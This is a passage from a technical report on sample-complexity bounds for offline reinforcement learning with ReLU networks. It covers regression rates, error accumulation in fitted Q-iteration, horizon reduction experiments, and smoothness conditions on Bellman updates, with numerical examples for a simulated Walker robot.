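The constant function ½ has a squared error of at most 0.25 on this scale, so a million transitions guarantee little for the Walker and nothing for the larger robot. The recommended network for 24 inputs is a practical size, only about twice as large as the one with 73,985 weights, but it still fits a general smooth function badly. A smaller network would approximate the function less accurately, and a larger one would fit more noise.

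The logarithmic factors left out here are large. Suzuki's bound has an extra factor of $\log^2 n$, about 190 at n = 10⁶, and Schmidt-Hieber's has $\log^3 n$, about 2,600. They raise even the error for four inputs from 0.001 to 0.19 and 2.6, respectively. Schmidt-Hieber thinks most of the $\log^3 n$ factor is probably an artefact of the proof. Ou and Bölcskei proved a bound with no logarithmic factor for Lipschitz functions (α = 1) and fully connected networks of fixed width. The best earlier bound for such networks had a factor of $\log^6 n$, about seven million at n = 10⁶. Nagler's approximation theorem makes the same improvement possible for every α.

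Schmidt-Hieber also uses the oracle inequality to prove a lower bound on network size. If networks with many fewer than $\varepsilon^{-d/\alpha}$ weights could approximate every function of smoothness α to within ε, the inequality would give an estimator that beats the minimax rate, which is impossible. The resulting bound matches the one from Yarotsky's sign-pattern argument up to a factor of L log(1/ε), and the proof doesn't use VC dimension.

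### Why very deep networks do not learn faster

Very deep networks of fixed width reach an approximation error of $S^{-2\alpha/d}$ with S weights, where the exponent is twice the usual one. They still cannot learn faster than the minimax rate, because their log covering number grows like S·L, where L is the depth, rather than like S. At fixed width, S is proportional to L, so the log covering number grows like L².

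Ou and Bölcskei work this out for Lipschitz functions of one variable. With depth L, the approximation error is of order $L^{-2}$ and the log covering number is of order $L^2$. The squared approximation error $L^{-4}$ balances $L^2/n$ at $L=n^{1/6}$, which gives a squared error of $n^{-2/3}$. An ordinary network achieves the same rate with $S=n^{1/3}$ weights. At $n=10^6$, ignoring constants, the first network has depth 10, the ordinary network has 100 weights, and both have a squared error of $10^{-4}$.

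The same holds for any combination of width and depth. Nagler's formula gives an approximation error of $(m^2L^2\log m)^{-\alpha/d}$. For a fixed δ and deep networks, the log covering number is of the same order as the quantity in brackets, which we call V. The squared error is then about $V^{-2\alpha/d}+V/n$, however V is divided among width, depth and digits per weight. Using fewer but more precise weights can therefore reduce S while leaving V unchanged.

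The limit is in fact a property of the target functions. Ou and Bölcskei build on a theorem of Yang and Barron, which gives the best squared error κ² that any method can guarantee over a bounded class of functions. It is the solution of

$$\kappa^2=\frac{\log\mathcal M(\kappa)}{n},$$

where $\mathcal M(\kappa)$ is the largest number of functions in the class that are all more than κ apart. For functions of smoothness α in d variables, $\log\mathcal M(\kappa)$ is of order $\kappa^{-d/\alpha}$, and solving the equation gives $\kappa^2=n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$ again. Networks do not appear in this calculation at all. A class of networks reaches the rate if it approximates the targets to within κ and its own log covering number is no larger than theirs, up to constants.

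Schmidt-Hieber's upper bound gets worse with every added layer, and he notes that practitioners have also found that networks with too many layers perform worse. Residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, overcome this problem in practice, but his theorem does not cover them.

### What networks gain over kernel methods

Many older methods also reach the minimax rate for Hölder functions, so that rate alone is no reason to prefer a network. Networks and these methods differ on targets with Besov smoothness, which can be rougher in some places than in others.

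A Besov class has a second parameter p, which controls how the average over the space treats rough spots. For p = ∞ the smoothness condition holds everywhere, as in a Hölder class. The smaller p is, the less a few sharp spikes count. For p below 2, Suzuki compares networks with linear estimators, such as kernel ridge regression and averaging over neighbours, whose predictions are weighted sums of the targets with weights that depend only on the inputs. A linear estimator therefore has to fix how widely it averages around each point without using the targets. If the function has one jump and long flat stretches, a wide average blurs the jump and a narrow one lets noise into the flat parts. A least-squares network can put its kinks where the targets change quickly.

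With d = 1 and α = p = 1, the class includes functions with jumps. No linear estimator can guarantee a squared error below order $n^{-1/2}$ for this class, while the best network reaches $n^{-2/3}$ up to logarithms. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an error of 10⁻⁴ takes 10⁸ samples with a linear method and 10⁶ with a network. This advantage is not unique to networks, since Suzuki credits an earlier shrinkage estimator, which sets small coefficients to zero, with the same optimal rate for much of the one-dimensional case.

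Suzuki's lower bound for linear estimators covers only one input variable. For more variables the paper compares approximation errors instead, and networks still do better. But the theorem for networks requires $\alpha>d(1/p-1/2)$. With 24 inputs and α = 2, p must be above 1.71, so the theorem covers functions only slightly spikier than p = 2 allows. It is unclear whether the steep parts of the Walker's value function, near the postures from which it falls, would meet this condition.

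Within that range the gap is still large. When p = 1.8, a method that combines a fixed set of S basis functions has a worst-case error of order $S^{-1/36}$, and a network with S weights has one of order $S^{-1/12}$. To halve the error, the network needs 4,096 times as many weights, and the fixed basis needs about 70 billion times as many terms. Both factors grow exponentially with d. Uneven roughness hurts networks much less than linear methods, but as Suzuki notes, networks do not avoid the curse of dimensionality in a plain Besov class.

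### Other ways to measure the class

The VC dimension, which Yarotsky used to bound approximation, can replace the covering number in these arguments. It also grows roughly like S·L, so it gives nearly the same rate. It does not depend on the size of the weights, so it is the natural choice for networks with unbounded weights. Covering numbers give sharper results when the weights are bounded. Ou and Bölcskei removed the factor of $\log^6 n$ by pairing a covering bound with an approximation theorem whose weights never exceed 1. The earlier proof combined VC bounds with arbitrarily large weights.

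Rademacher complexity measures how closely some function in the class can match, on average, random signs (+1 or −1) assigned to the logged inputs. The standard version considers the whole class and usually leads to a bound of order $\sqrt{S/n}$. The local version considers only functions near the target, which differ little from one another and so cannot match many signs, and it recovers $S/n$. The factor e had the same effect in the oracle inequality. For the small control problem in the table, $S/n$ is 0.001 and $\sqrt{S/n}$ is 0.03.

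### The network that least squares would choose

The rates above all hold for the network that minimises the squared error on the logged data over the whole class. Suzuki calls the resulting bound "ideal", meaning that it is valid only if that network can be computed. For sparse networks, exact minimisation means choosing the best positions for the S nonzero weights as well as their values. The usual training methods do not search over positions, and ordinary gradient descent leaves nearly all the weights nonzero. Suzuki suggests approximating the solution with a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero. Fan and colleagues point to dropout, which sets random parts of the network to zero during training. Neither method is guaranteed to find the minimiser.

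The sparsity requirement is the easier of the two to drop. Ou and Bölcskei use fully connected networks, so training does not have to search for the positions of the nonzero weights, and they keep the networks small by limiting width and depth. The weights must still stay between −1 and 1, which a training algorithm can enforce by clipping them after every step.

The minimisation requirement is harder to remove. Ou and Bölcskei allow a small slack, no larger than the squared approximation error. Schmidt-Hieber proves that some such condition is necessary. When the gap Δ is larger than the rate with its logarithms, the prediction error is of the same order as Δ. So a network estimator attains the minimax rate, up to logarithms, only if training brings its error on the logged data close to the lowest possible.

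Δ cannot be computed from a training run, because it depends on the unknown global minimum. Schmidt-Hieber mentions a heuristic argument from the physics of disordered magnets that the local minima of large networks have loss values in a narrow band above the global minimum. If this were proved, the width of the band would bound Δ for any method that ends in a local minimum.

One way around the problem is to study networks so wide that their weights barely move during training. These networks behave almost like a kernel method, so researchers can analyse the training itself. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues note that one such analysis of offline learning needs a width of order $n^{10}$, while their own theorem for exact minimisers needs $n^{2/5}$. For a million transitions, that is 10⁶⁰ units per layer instead of about 250. The functions such wide networks learn are also approximately linear in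 a fixed set of features, so the networks should lose their advantage over kernel methods on Besov functions. Other guarantees for gradient descent need the target to have more structure than smoothness.

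## How regression errors accumulate in fitted Q-iteration

A regression bound for a single round of fitted Q-iteration limits how far the new estimate $Q_k$ lies from the Bellman update $T^*Q_{k-1}$, on average over the logged states and actions. But the algorithm runs for hundreds of rounds, builds each round's targets from the previous estimate, and derives its policy from the last one. With Q still on a scale from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, the bounds below allow the final policy's value to fall short of optimal by about 20,000 times the error of a single round.

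Offsetting this factor requires a smaller regression error, so a long horizon increases the amount of data needed far more when the state has many dimensions. For a general function with α = 2 in 24 dimensions, an error ten times smaller takes 10¹⁴ times as much data, compared with 100 times in linear regression.

### Errors in policy evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation is the simpler case, because the policy π stays fixed. Let $e_k=Q_k-T^\pi Q_{k-1}$ be the error of round k, and let $P^\pi$ be the operator that averages a function over the next state and the action π takes there. $T^\pi$ leaves $Q^\pi$ unchanged, so the reward cancels in the difference:

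$$Q_k-Q^\pi=\gamma P^\pi(Q_{k-1}-Q^\pi)+e_k .$$

Applying this K times gives

$$Q_K-Q^\pi=\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\gamma^j(P^\pi)^j e_{K-j}+\gamma^K(P^\pi)^K(Q_0-Q^\pi).$$

The term $(P^\pi)^je_{K-j}$ is the average error of round K − j over the states and actions that π reaches j steps later. An error in the last round has a weight of 1. At γ = 0.99, an error made 100 rounds earlier has a weight of 0.37, and the weights add up to at most H = 100.

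The regression controls $e_k$ only on average over the log's distribution μ, while the sum needs its average over the places π visits. If π visits no region more than κ times as often as the log does, the mean squared error there is at most κ times as large, and its root at most √κ times. For example, if a region makes up 1% of the log and the policy spends a quarter of its time in it, κ is at least 25 and the root-mean-square error may be five times larger than on the log. Adding up the terms, the error in the policy's estimated value is at most

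$$H\sqrt{\kappa}\,\max_k\|e_k\|_\mu+\gamma^K .$$

The last term is the error left from the starting guess. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues average the squared errors before taking the root, which makes this term larger, at $\sqrt H\,\gamma^{K/2}$. At γ = 0.99, reducing it to 0.01 takes about 1,375 rounds instead of 460. If every round uses the same log, the extra rounds add only computing time.

In tasks that end after a fixed number of steps H, the influence of the starting guess disappears. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) studies a related algorithm that fits a value for each state and picks actions with a predictive model. The state includes the number of steps left, and a value with h steps left depends only on values with h − 1 steps left. The starting guess therefore has no influence after H − 1 rounds, and only errors from the last H − 1 rounds affect the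 result.

With a fixed horizon, however, if one log spreads its transitions evenly over all H levels, each level gets a 1/H share. A policy is always at exactly one level, so the concentrability κ is at least H. Kolomeytsev bounds how the penalty for sharing one distribution across levels grows with the horizon and constructs a family of examples that attains the bound, so a better proof could not remove this growth.

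### From a wrong value to a wrong policy

One complication that fitted Q-iteration adds is the maximum in $T^*$. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues handle it by bounding $Q^*-Q_K$ from both sides. For the upper bound, they replace the maximum with the optimal policy's action, which gives a discounted sum of errors along that policy's path. For the lower bound, they use the greedy action for each round's estimate. The errors are then summed along the path of a policy that changes at every step, acting greedily on $Q_{K-1}$, then on $Q_{K-2}$, and so on. These policies aren't known in advance, so the theorem assumes that κ bounds the visits of every policy, including those that change from step to step.

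The second complication is that the learner acts on the estimate. Suppose $Q_K$ is within b of $Q^*$ everywhere. The estimate may be b too high for a bad action and b too low for the best one, so the chosen action can be up to 2b worse than the best. The policy can make such a mistake at each of roughly H steps and lose about 2bH in total. Since b can itself be H times the error of one round, the loss grows with H². Nguyen-Tang and colleagues prove

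$$V^*-V^{\pi_K}\le 2\gamma H^2\sqrt\kappa\,\max_k\|Q_k-T^*Q_{k-1}\|_\mu+2\gamma^{1+K/2}H^{3/2},$$

where $\pi_K$ is the policy that fitted Q-iteration returns. With H = 100 and perfect coverage (κ = 1), a guaranteed loss of at most 0.1 requires a root-mean-square error of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ in every round.

This is a worst case in which all errors have the same sign. If the errors at successive steps had independent random signs, their discounted sum would be about seven times the error of one step, not 100 times. But the maximum favours actions whose values are overestimated because of noise, so errors in fitted Q-iteration tend to be positive and cannot be relied on to cancel.

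### A fresh batch in every round

Fan and colleagues combine this kind of error propagation analysis with the regression theory for ReLU networks. Each round has its own batch of n transitions, so each regression is an ordinary regression problem and an oracle inequality like Schmidt-Hieber's applies directly.

Fan and colleagues use a milder measure of coverage than κ. They take the root-mean-square density ratio between the policy's distribution after m steps and the data distribution, and average it over m with weights $m\gamma^{m-1}$, which add up to H². The factor m appears because an error that matters m steps ahead can arise in m ways, depending on how many of the steps come from the rounds of the algorithm and how many from acting on the final estimate. Poor coverage in the distant future has little effect on this measure, and a small region with a very high ratio affects it less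 than it affects κ.

If the reward and transition densities have smoothness α, the policy's loss is of order

$$|A|\,H^2\,n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)},$$

times the coverage coefficient and logarithms, plus a leftover that shrinks like $\gamma^K$. Here |A| is the number of actions, and d counts only the state. (The theorem also covers functions composed of simpler ones, for which the rate depends on fewer variables.) The covering-number step of the proof would support the square root of |A|, which lowers the factor for the Walker with three settings per joint command from 729 to 27.

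The exponent matches Stone's minimax rate, and Fan and colleagues conclude that the rate cannot be improved. However, n is the size of one batch, and each round uses a new batch. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the leftover term in their bound is $4\gamma^{K+1}H$, and reducing it to 0.01 at γ = 0.99 takes about 1,050 rounds. Splitting the standard log of 100,000 transitions into that many batches leaves about 95 transitions for each regression.

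Equal batches also waste data, because early rounds have less weight in the final error. Kolomeytsev derives the best division of fresh samples in the finite-horizon setting. In a similar calculation for the discounted case, with d = 24, α = 2 and 1,000 rounds, making the early batches much smaller achieves the same bound with about 280 equal batches' worth of data instead of 1,000. For long horizons, splitting still multiplies the data needed by more than H.

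Fan and colleagues mention that their algorithm could be extended to a fixed log of data using an analysis by Antos and co-authors (2008). As of November 2026, *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* still uses Fan and colleagues' rate for fresh data as its benchmark. It also cites a separate analysis of fitted Q-iteration with ReLU networks on dependent data, such as successive transitions from one trajectory.

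### Reusing the whole log

Most practitioners reuse all their data in every round, so $Q_{k-1}$ depends on the same transitions that the next regression is fitted to. Suppose rewards are noisy and one logged transition has an unusually high reward. The first round makes $Q_1$ too high near that state and action. In the Walker, the next state comes a fraction of a second later and lies nearby, so $Q_1$ is probably too high there as well. The target of the second round adds the logged reward to the value of the next state, so it counts the same high reward twice. The regression proof requires the noise to average to zero around the Bellman update, and with reused data it no longer does. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues point out that an earlier analysis by Le and co-authors (2019) overlooked this dependence.

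Their remedy is to prove a bound for all possible previous estimates at once. For any network Q in the class $\mathcal F$, let $\hat f^{Q}$ be the network that least squares would choose if the targets came from Q. Whatever estimates the algorithm produces,

$$\max_k\|Q_k-T^*Q_{k-1}\|_\mu\le\sup_{Q\in\mathcal F}\|\hat f^{Q}-T^*Q\|_\mu .$$

The right-hand side no longer mentions the rounds. In outline, the argument to bound it goes as follows:

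1. Before looking at the data, make a finite list of functions such that the Bellman update of every network in the class lies close to one of them.
2. Each function on the list is fixed in advance, so its targets have the right mean and the usual concentration inequalities apply.
3. Make the chance of failure for each function so small that all the inequalities probably hold together. This adds the logarithm of the list's length to the required sample size.
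4. The actual $Q_{k-1}$ has a Bellman update close to some function on the list, so its regression is accurate too.

One list serves every round, so the sample size does not grow with K. The sample complexity for learning a policy is

$$n\approx H^{4+4d/\alpha}\,\kappa^{1+d/\alpha}\,\varepsilon^{-2-2d/\alpha},$$

up to logarithms, and for evaluating one it is the same with $H^{2+2d/\alpha}$. Both follow from the error propagation. A single round with error e takes about $e^{-2-2d/\alpha}$ transitions, and e has to be ε/(H²√κ) for learning and ε/(H√κ) for evaluation.

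Ordinary regression needs only $\varepsilon^{-2-d/\alpha}$ samples. The theorem requires more because its proof uses a longer list of functions to cover the function class. It assumes that every Bellman update lies in a Besov ball of smoothness $\alpha$, and the logarithm of the number of functions needed to cover that ball to within $\delta$ is of order $\delta^{-d/\alpha}$. The proof compares squared errors, which must be accurate to within $\varepsilon^2$ to guarantee a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$, so it uses $\delta \approx \varepsilon^2$, which doubles the exponent $d/\alpha$. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues acknowledge the gap to the minimax regression rate and leave a lower bound for reused data to future work.

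The list can be much shorter. $T^*$ shrinks the largest gap between two functions by a factor γ, so applying it to a covering of the networks gives an equally long covering of their Bellman updates. For networks with S weights and moderate depth, the logarithm of that length is about S log(1/δ), which only doubles when δ goes from ε to ε². The error this adds is of no larger order than the error the regression already incurs from its own class of networks.

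Lee, Cristello Sarteau and Kosorok (2026), in *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs*, prove a bound of this form. They study tasks with repeating stages, such as the parts of a day in managing type 1 diabetes, and an ordinary decision process is the special case of one stage with one step. Their algorithm reuses all the data, and the number of rounds appears only inside a logarithm. Their result corresponds to

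$$n\approx H^{4+2d/\alpha}\,\kappa^{1+d/(2\alpha)}\,\varepsilon^{-2-d/\alpha}.$$

Two details of the paper need correcting before one can rely on this formula. The theorem assumes only that the networks can approximate $Q^*$, but each round regresses on $T^*Q_{k-1}$, so they must approximate the Bellman updates too. The paper also combines the fast approximation rate of very deep ReLU networks with a log covering number that grows only in proportion to depth, which would give a faster rate than Stone's minimax rate. At fixed width, the log covering number grows like the square of the depth, which gives the usual regression exponent used in the formula above.

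Chen and colleagues avoid repeated regressions. They first learn a model of the transitions, then fit a single network that changes as little as possible under the model's Bellman operator. For ReLU networks, the squared error of this fit is of order $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}\log^7 n$ relative to the squared range of Q. This error measures how much a Bellman update changes the network, and the distance to $Q^*$ can be up to H times larger than that change. The factor $\log^7 n$ is about 10⁸ at n = 10⁶, and the error in the learned model is additional.

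### Smoothness that grows with the dimension

Nguyen-Tang and colleagues' theorem requires α > d/min(p, 2), where p is the Besov parameter for sharp spikes. This means d/α is below 2 for any p, so the exponent of 1/ε is below 6, that of κ is below 3, and that of H is below 12 for policy learning. Ignoring constants, κ and H, an error of 0.1 needs at most a million samples, even if the state has thousands of dimensions.

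The curse of dimensionality remains in the theorem's condition that the smoothness α exceed d/2, where d is the input dimension. The Walker's 30 inputs require α > 15, and a 64×64 colour image requires α > 6,144. At α = 2, the value used in the earlier tables, the theorem covers only inputs with fewer than four dimensions. A function of 30 variables has about 345 billion partial derivatives up to order 15, and bounding all of them is a strong restriction, so the class of functions that the theorem covers becomes very narrow as d grows.

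The condition α > d/2 comes from how the proof measures the set of possible targets. The proof adds up contributions from finer and finer coverings, and the covering of radius δ contributes an amount proportional to $\delta^{1-d/(2\alpha)}$, which shrinks with δ only if α > d/2. Fan and colleagues, who work with Hölder functions, need no such condition, and neither do Lee and colleagues in the Hölder case. Their bounds therefore apply to less smooth functions, but they contain the full exponent d/α.

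### An example with four dimensions

For d = 4, α = 3 and ε = 0.1, d/α = 4/3 and the smoothness condition holds. Plain regression needs about 2,150 samples, while Nguyen-Tang and colleagues' bound gives about 46,000 without its horizon factor. The table adds the horizon factor for H = 100. It assumes perfect coverage and ignores constants, logarithms and the number of actions.

| Bound | Samples without H | Factor from H = 100 | Total |
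|---|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | 2,150 | none | 2,150 |
| Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, evaluation | 46,000 | $10^{9.3}$ | $10^{14}$ |
| Lee and colleagues, learning | 2,150 | $10^{13.3}$ | $10^{16.7}$ |
| Fan and colleagues, learning | 2,150 | $10^{15.3}$ | $10^{18.7}$ |
| Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, learning | 46,000 | $10^{18.7}$ | $10^{23.3}$ |

Collecting 10²³ transitions is neither possible nor necessary. Some learners get reasonable policies from the 100,000 transitions in the Walker logs discussed earlier. The totals are sample sizes that suffice for the worst function in a large class when all the errors add up in the worst way, so they do not predict how much data a particular task takes.

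The table is no guide to choosing an algorithm either. The bound for reused data is larger than the one for split data, although splitting discards nearly all the logged data in every round. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues describe their bound as better for long horizons, but this holds only if α > 2d. At H = 100 and ε = 0.1, it requires α > 2.5d, which means more than 10 derivatives for four inputs and more than 75 for the Walker. Lee and colleagues' bound for reused data is the smallest of the three for learning, so most of the difference between the bounds came from the proofs.

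Error propagation divides the permitted regression error by H², and the number of samples needed grows as the inverse of that error raised to the power 2 + d/α. The horizon therefore multiplies the number of samples by at least $H^{4+2d/\alpha}$ in all these bounds. With H = 100, this factor would be H⁴, or 10⁸, for a model with a fixed number of parameters. For a Hölder function with α = 2 and the Walker's 24 state numbers, it is $H^{28}$, or 10⁵⁶, and it multiplies the 10¹⁴ samples needed for the regression itself. A method that halves the effective horizon reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 16 for the fixed-parameter model and about 270 million for the Hölder function.

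Some of this dependence on H is probably avoidable. For finite state spaces, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues list an evaluation bound with a factor of H⁴ and later results that are nearly optimal, with a factor of H³, or H² if the dynamics are the same at every step. All the ReLU network bounds above have larger factors.

### Experiments with long horizons

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested how errors build up in a task called the combination lock. The task has 256 to 4,096 states in a row and two actions. The correct action in each state moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The data cover all states and actions evenly, so coverage is not an issue.

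They compared two versions of a deep Q-network. The standard version builds its target from one reward and the estimated value of the next state. The other uses the sum of 64 rewards and the estimated value of the state 64 steps later, so information passes through one sixty-fourth as many Bellman updates. Both have the same optimal Q-function. As the lock got longer, the one-step version's performance fell faster. The two versions fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step version was much further from the true $Q^*$, and its error grew with the distance from the goal. This matches the error propagation formula. A larger network, a lower learning rate or slower target updates helped little or not at all.

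The same paper tested offline learners on four hard simulated robot tasks: moving eight cubes, two versions of a button puzzle, and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. The datasets ranged from one million to one billion transitions. To separate the effect of the horizon from other difficulties, Park and colleagues gave the learners low-dimensional states instead of images and checked that the same scripted data collection was good enough for easier versions of the tasks. Four standard methods, each using networks with four layers of 1,024 units and trained for five million steps, often stopped improving well below full success. All four failed completely on the cubes, even with a billion transitions. A network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, did better on some tasks but did not master them.

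More data alone could not have fixed this. If the dataset grows but the network and training time stay the same, approximation and optimisation errors remain, and Bellman updates amplify whatever error is left. Replacing one-step targets with n-step targets, while keeping the same network and training objective, substantially improved results on many of the tasks.

In the bounds, n-step targets replace γ with $\gamma^n$. With γ = 0.99 and n = 64, the effective horizon falls from 100 to about 2.1. In the four-dimensional example, the horizon factor in Nguyen-Tang and colleagues' bound for learning would fall from $10^{18.7}$ to about 1,000. But the 64 rewards come from the logged actions rather than the best ones. The target therefore estimates the value of copying the logged actions for 64 steps, which is close to optimal only if the log's short segments are good.

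*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that methods learning only from fixed-length segments can be fundamentally unable to distinguish an optimal policy from a worse one, even in simple deterministic tasks with unlimited data. The paper presents this result as a complement to those of Park and colleagues, because it identifies when shortening the horizon is unsafe and does not dispute that doing so often helps.

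A long horizon also makes the policy harder to learn, an effect the error bounds above leave out. On the cubes, methods that imitated the logged data with a single policy made no progress. Splitting the policy into one part that chooses an intermediate goal and another that chooses actions to reach it led to some success. Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, combines this split with n-step values. It samples several goals that resemble those in the logged data, picks the one with the highest estimated value, and then imitates the logged actions to reach it. SHARSA and a variant of it were the only methods that made real progress on all four tasks, but neither solved all of them, and their results did not always improve with more data.

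## When Bellman updates are smooth enough for these bounds

The bounds on fitted Q-iteration require the Bellman update of each estimate to be smooth. Each estimate is a ReLU network, so it has kinks, some of which may come from fitting noise. Random transitions in the system that produced the data smooth these kinks out in the update, but deterministic transitions preserve them.

### Bellman completeness

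The usual general assumption is Bellman completeness, which holds when the Bellman update of any function in the class $\mathcal F$ also lies in $\mathcal F$, or close to it. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) traces the assumption to Munos and Szepesvári's 2008 analysis of fitted value iteration. Jiang and Xie note that completeness is generally stronger than realizability, which only requires the class to contain the target Q-function. For a finite class, completeness implies realizability because repeated updates stay in the class and converge to $Q^\pi$.

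Realizability alone does not stop fitted Q-evaluation from diverging. One example has two states, one action and no rewards. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and each state supplies half of the logged data. The class contains the functions with f(1) = θ and f(2) = 2θ for every real θ. The true Q-function is zero, so θ = 0 represents it exactly. From any other θ, the regression targets are 2γθ in both states, and the least-squares fit multiplies θ by 6γ/5. At γ = 0.99, each round multiplies the estimate by about 1.19, so it grows by a factor of about 30 million in 100 rounds. The Bellman update of any nonzero function in the class has equal, nonzero values in the two states, so it lies outside the class.

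Enlarging a function class can break completeness, because the class must also represent the Bellman update of each new function. In this example, the class that contains only the zero function is complete, but adding the functions above makes it incomplete. Some assumption beyond realizability and good coverage is necessary in general, since Foster and co-authors proved in 2022 that these two do not suffice.

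### How random transitions smooth the update

Theory for ReLU networks replaces exact completeness with a smooth version, such as Nguyen-Tang and colleagues' assumption that all Bellman updates lie in a Besov ball. The approximation theorems then guarantee that some network is close to each update, so the class is approximately complete. Enlarging the network class does little harm if the dynamics smooth every bounded function, unlike in the two-state example.

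Nguyen-Tang and colleagues give a simple sufficient condition: the expected reward r(s, a) and, for each fixed s′, the transition density P(s′ | s, a) are smooth functions of s and a. To see why this is enough, write the update as

$$(T^*f)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\int P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\,ds',\qquad v(s')=\max_{a'}f(s',a').$$

The current state and action appear only in r and P, so differentiating the update with respect to them does not require differentiating v. This means v can have kinks or even jumps, as long as it is bounded. If v takes values between 0 and 1, a derivative of the update is at most the same derivative of r plus γ times the integral of the absolute derivative of P. The same argument works for evaluating any policy, even one that switches abruptly between actions. It also shows that $Q^*$ is smooth, because applying the update to $Q^*$ returns $Q^*$.

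Linear Markov decision processes are a well-known special case in which r and P are both linear in known features φ(s, a). The Bellman update of any function is then also linear in φ, so the class of linear functions of φ is exactly complete.

### Smoothness has a price in the constants

Suppose each coordinate of the next state equals its current value plus a push from the action plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The Gaussian density has derivatives of every order, so the Bellman update does too, but they can be large when σ is small. In one dimension, the slope can reach 0.4/σ and the second derivative 0.48/σ². These limits are about 4 and 48 for σ = 0.1, and about 40 and 4,800 for σ = 0.01.

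In general, the bound on derivatives of order α grows like $\sigma^{-\alpha}$. A function class whose derivatives are C times larger needs $C^{d/\alpha}$ times as many samples, so the noise level multiplies the required sample size by about $\sigma^{-d}$, whatever α is. For a state described by 24 numbers, halving the noise multiplies the required sample size by 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

Because the Gaussian has many derivatives, one could set α = 24, which lowers the classical requirement from $\varepsilon^{-14}$ to $\varepsilon^{-3}$. At σ = ε = 0.1 the requirement would still be about 10²⁷ samples, because the factor $\sigma^{-d}$ alone is 10²⁴. The exponential dependence on d is now in the constant instead of the exponent of ε.

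The same trade-off appears in the continuous-time problems that Qi studies, where noise smooths the update in the state but not in the action. A shorter time step δ gives the noise less time to smooth the update. If the second derivatives of the update have Hölder exponent β, the bound on them grows like $\delta^{-(1+\beta)/2}$ as δ shrinks. Shorter steps also mean more updates, so each must be more accurate.

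When β is close to 1 and the state has 24 dimensions, the two effects together multiply the state part of Qi's network width by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, each time the step halves. Qi's theorem covers approximation with known dynamics and does not account for learning them from data.

### Deterministic dynamics

A deterministic system has no transition density. If the next state is h(s, a), the update is

$$(T^*f)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}f\big(h(s,a),a'\big),$$

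and every kink of the maximum reappears wherever h maps a state onto it. The simulated Walker is deterministic, so the sufficient condition fails for this report's own example.

Bellman updates can preserve Lipschitz continuity. Suppose h stretches distances by at most a factor Λ. If f has slope at most M, the update has slope at most the maximum slope of r plus γΛM. When γΛ is below 1, the slopes stay bounded over repeated updates and $Q^*$ is Lipschitz, which means α = 1. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues' requirement that α > d/2 then allows only one-dimensional inputs.

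When γΛ exceeds 1, the slopes can grow without limit. Summing the stretched differences over time guarantees a smoothness of only α = log(1/γ)/log Λ. If small differences in the posture of a robot losing its balance grow by 8% per step and γ = 0.99, the guaranteed smoothness is α = 0.13. The classical rate for 24 inputs would then require $\varepsilon^{-186}$ samples. This is a worst case, since the stretching may affect only a few directions or states.

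### A Q-function with exponentially many pieces

The worst case can occur even with one state variable. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a task in which the state s is a number between 0 and 1 and there are two actions. With effective horizon H,

$$h(s,0)=2s \bmod 1,\qquad h(s,1)=(2s+2^{-H}) \bmod 1.$$

Each of these functions is piecewise linear with at most three pieces. The reward is 1 if s is at least ½ and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for action 1.

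Both actions double s and drop the whole part, which shifts its binary digits one place to the left. Action 1 also adds 1 in position H, which flips that digit and sometimes carries into the digits before it. The reward depends on the first digit, so the digit in position H decides the reward about H steps later, when it reaches the front. The best policy therefore chooses action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 of the current state, which is about to move into position H, is 0.

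Binary digit H + 1 of s changes each time s moves by $2^{-(H+1)}$, so the optimal policy has $2^{H+1}$ pieces, which is 2,048 for H = 10 and about 10³⁰ for H = 100. A ReLU network with one input and three hidden layers of 256 units has at most 17 million pieces. $Q^*$ is a fractal with no derivative anywhere.

Dong and colleagues proved that even an approximate Q-function needs a number of linear pieces exponential in H if its greedy policy is to earn at least 92% of the optimal reward. No network of constant depth and width polynomial in H can therefore reach that level, however much data there is. They also show that the effect persists in a version with Lipschitz dynamics, so it does not depend on the jumps in h. Noise would limit the effect, though, because noise of size 0.001 in the next state blurs every binary digit after about the tenth.

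Dong and colleagues generated random tasks to see how often simple dynamics lead to complex optimal policies. Each task had one state variable, a horizon of 10 and dynamics of at most four pieces. Of 1,000 tasks with fully random dynamics, 8.6% had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. When the generator favoured strongly fluctuating dynamics, 68.7% of tasks had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces. On one such task, whose $Q^*$ has about 40,000 pieces, a deep Q-network did not get close to the optimum even with 16,384 hidden units and a million trajectories. A policy that searched three steps ahead with a learned model of the dynamics, and used the Q-network only after that, was nearly optimal.

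Dong and colleagues found no realistic task of this kind. In each case they checked, including simulated humanoids, a robot hand turning a cube and several manipulation benchmarks, a large enough network trained on enough data matched the best known performance. Their construction proves that simple dynamics do not guarantee a simple $Q^*$, but it gives no reason to think that the Walker's $Q^*$ is a fractal.

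### Minimising the Bellman residual

Fitted Q-iteration requires every intermediate update to be easy to approximate. One could instead search the network class directly for a function with a small Bellman residual, $Q-T^*Q$, which is zero only for $Q^*$. This would require only $Q^*$ to lie near the class.

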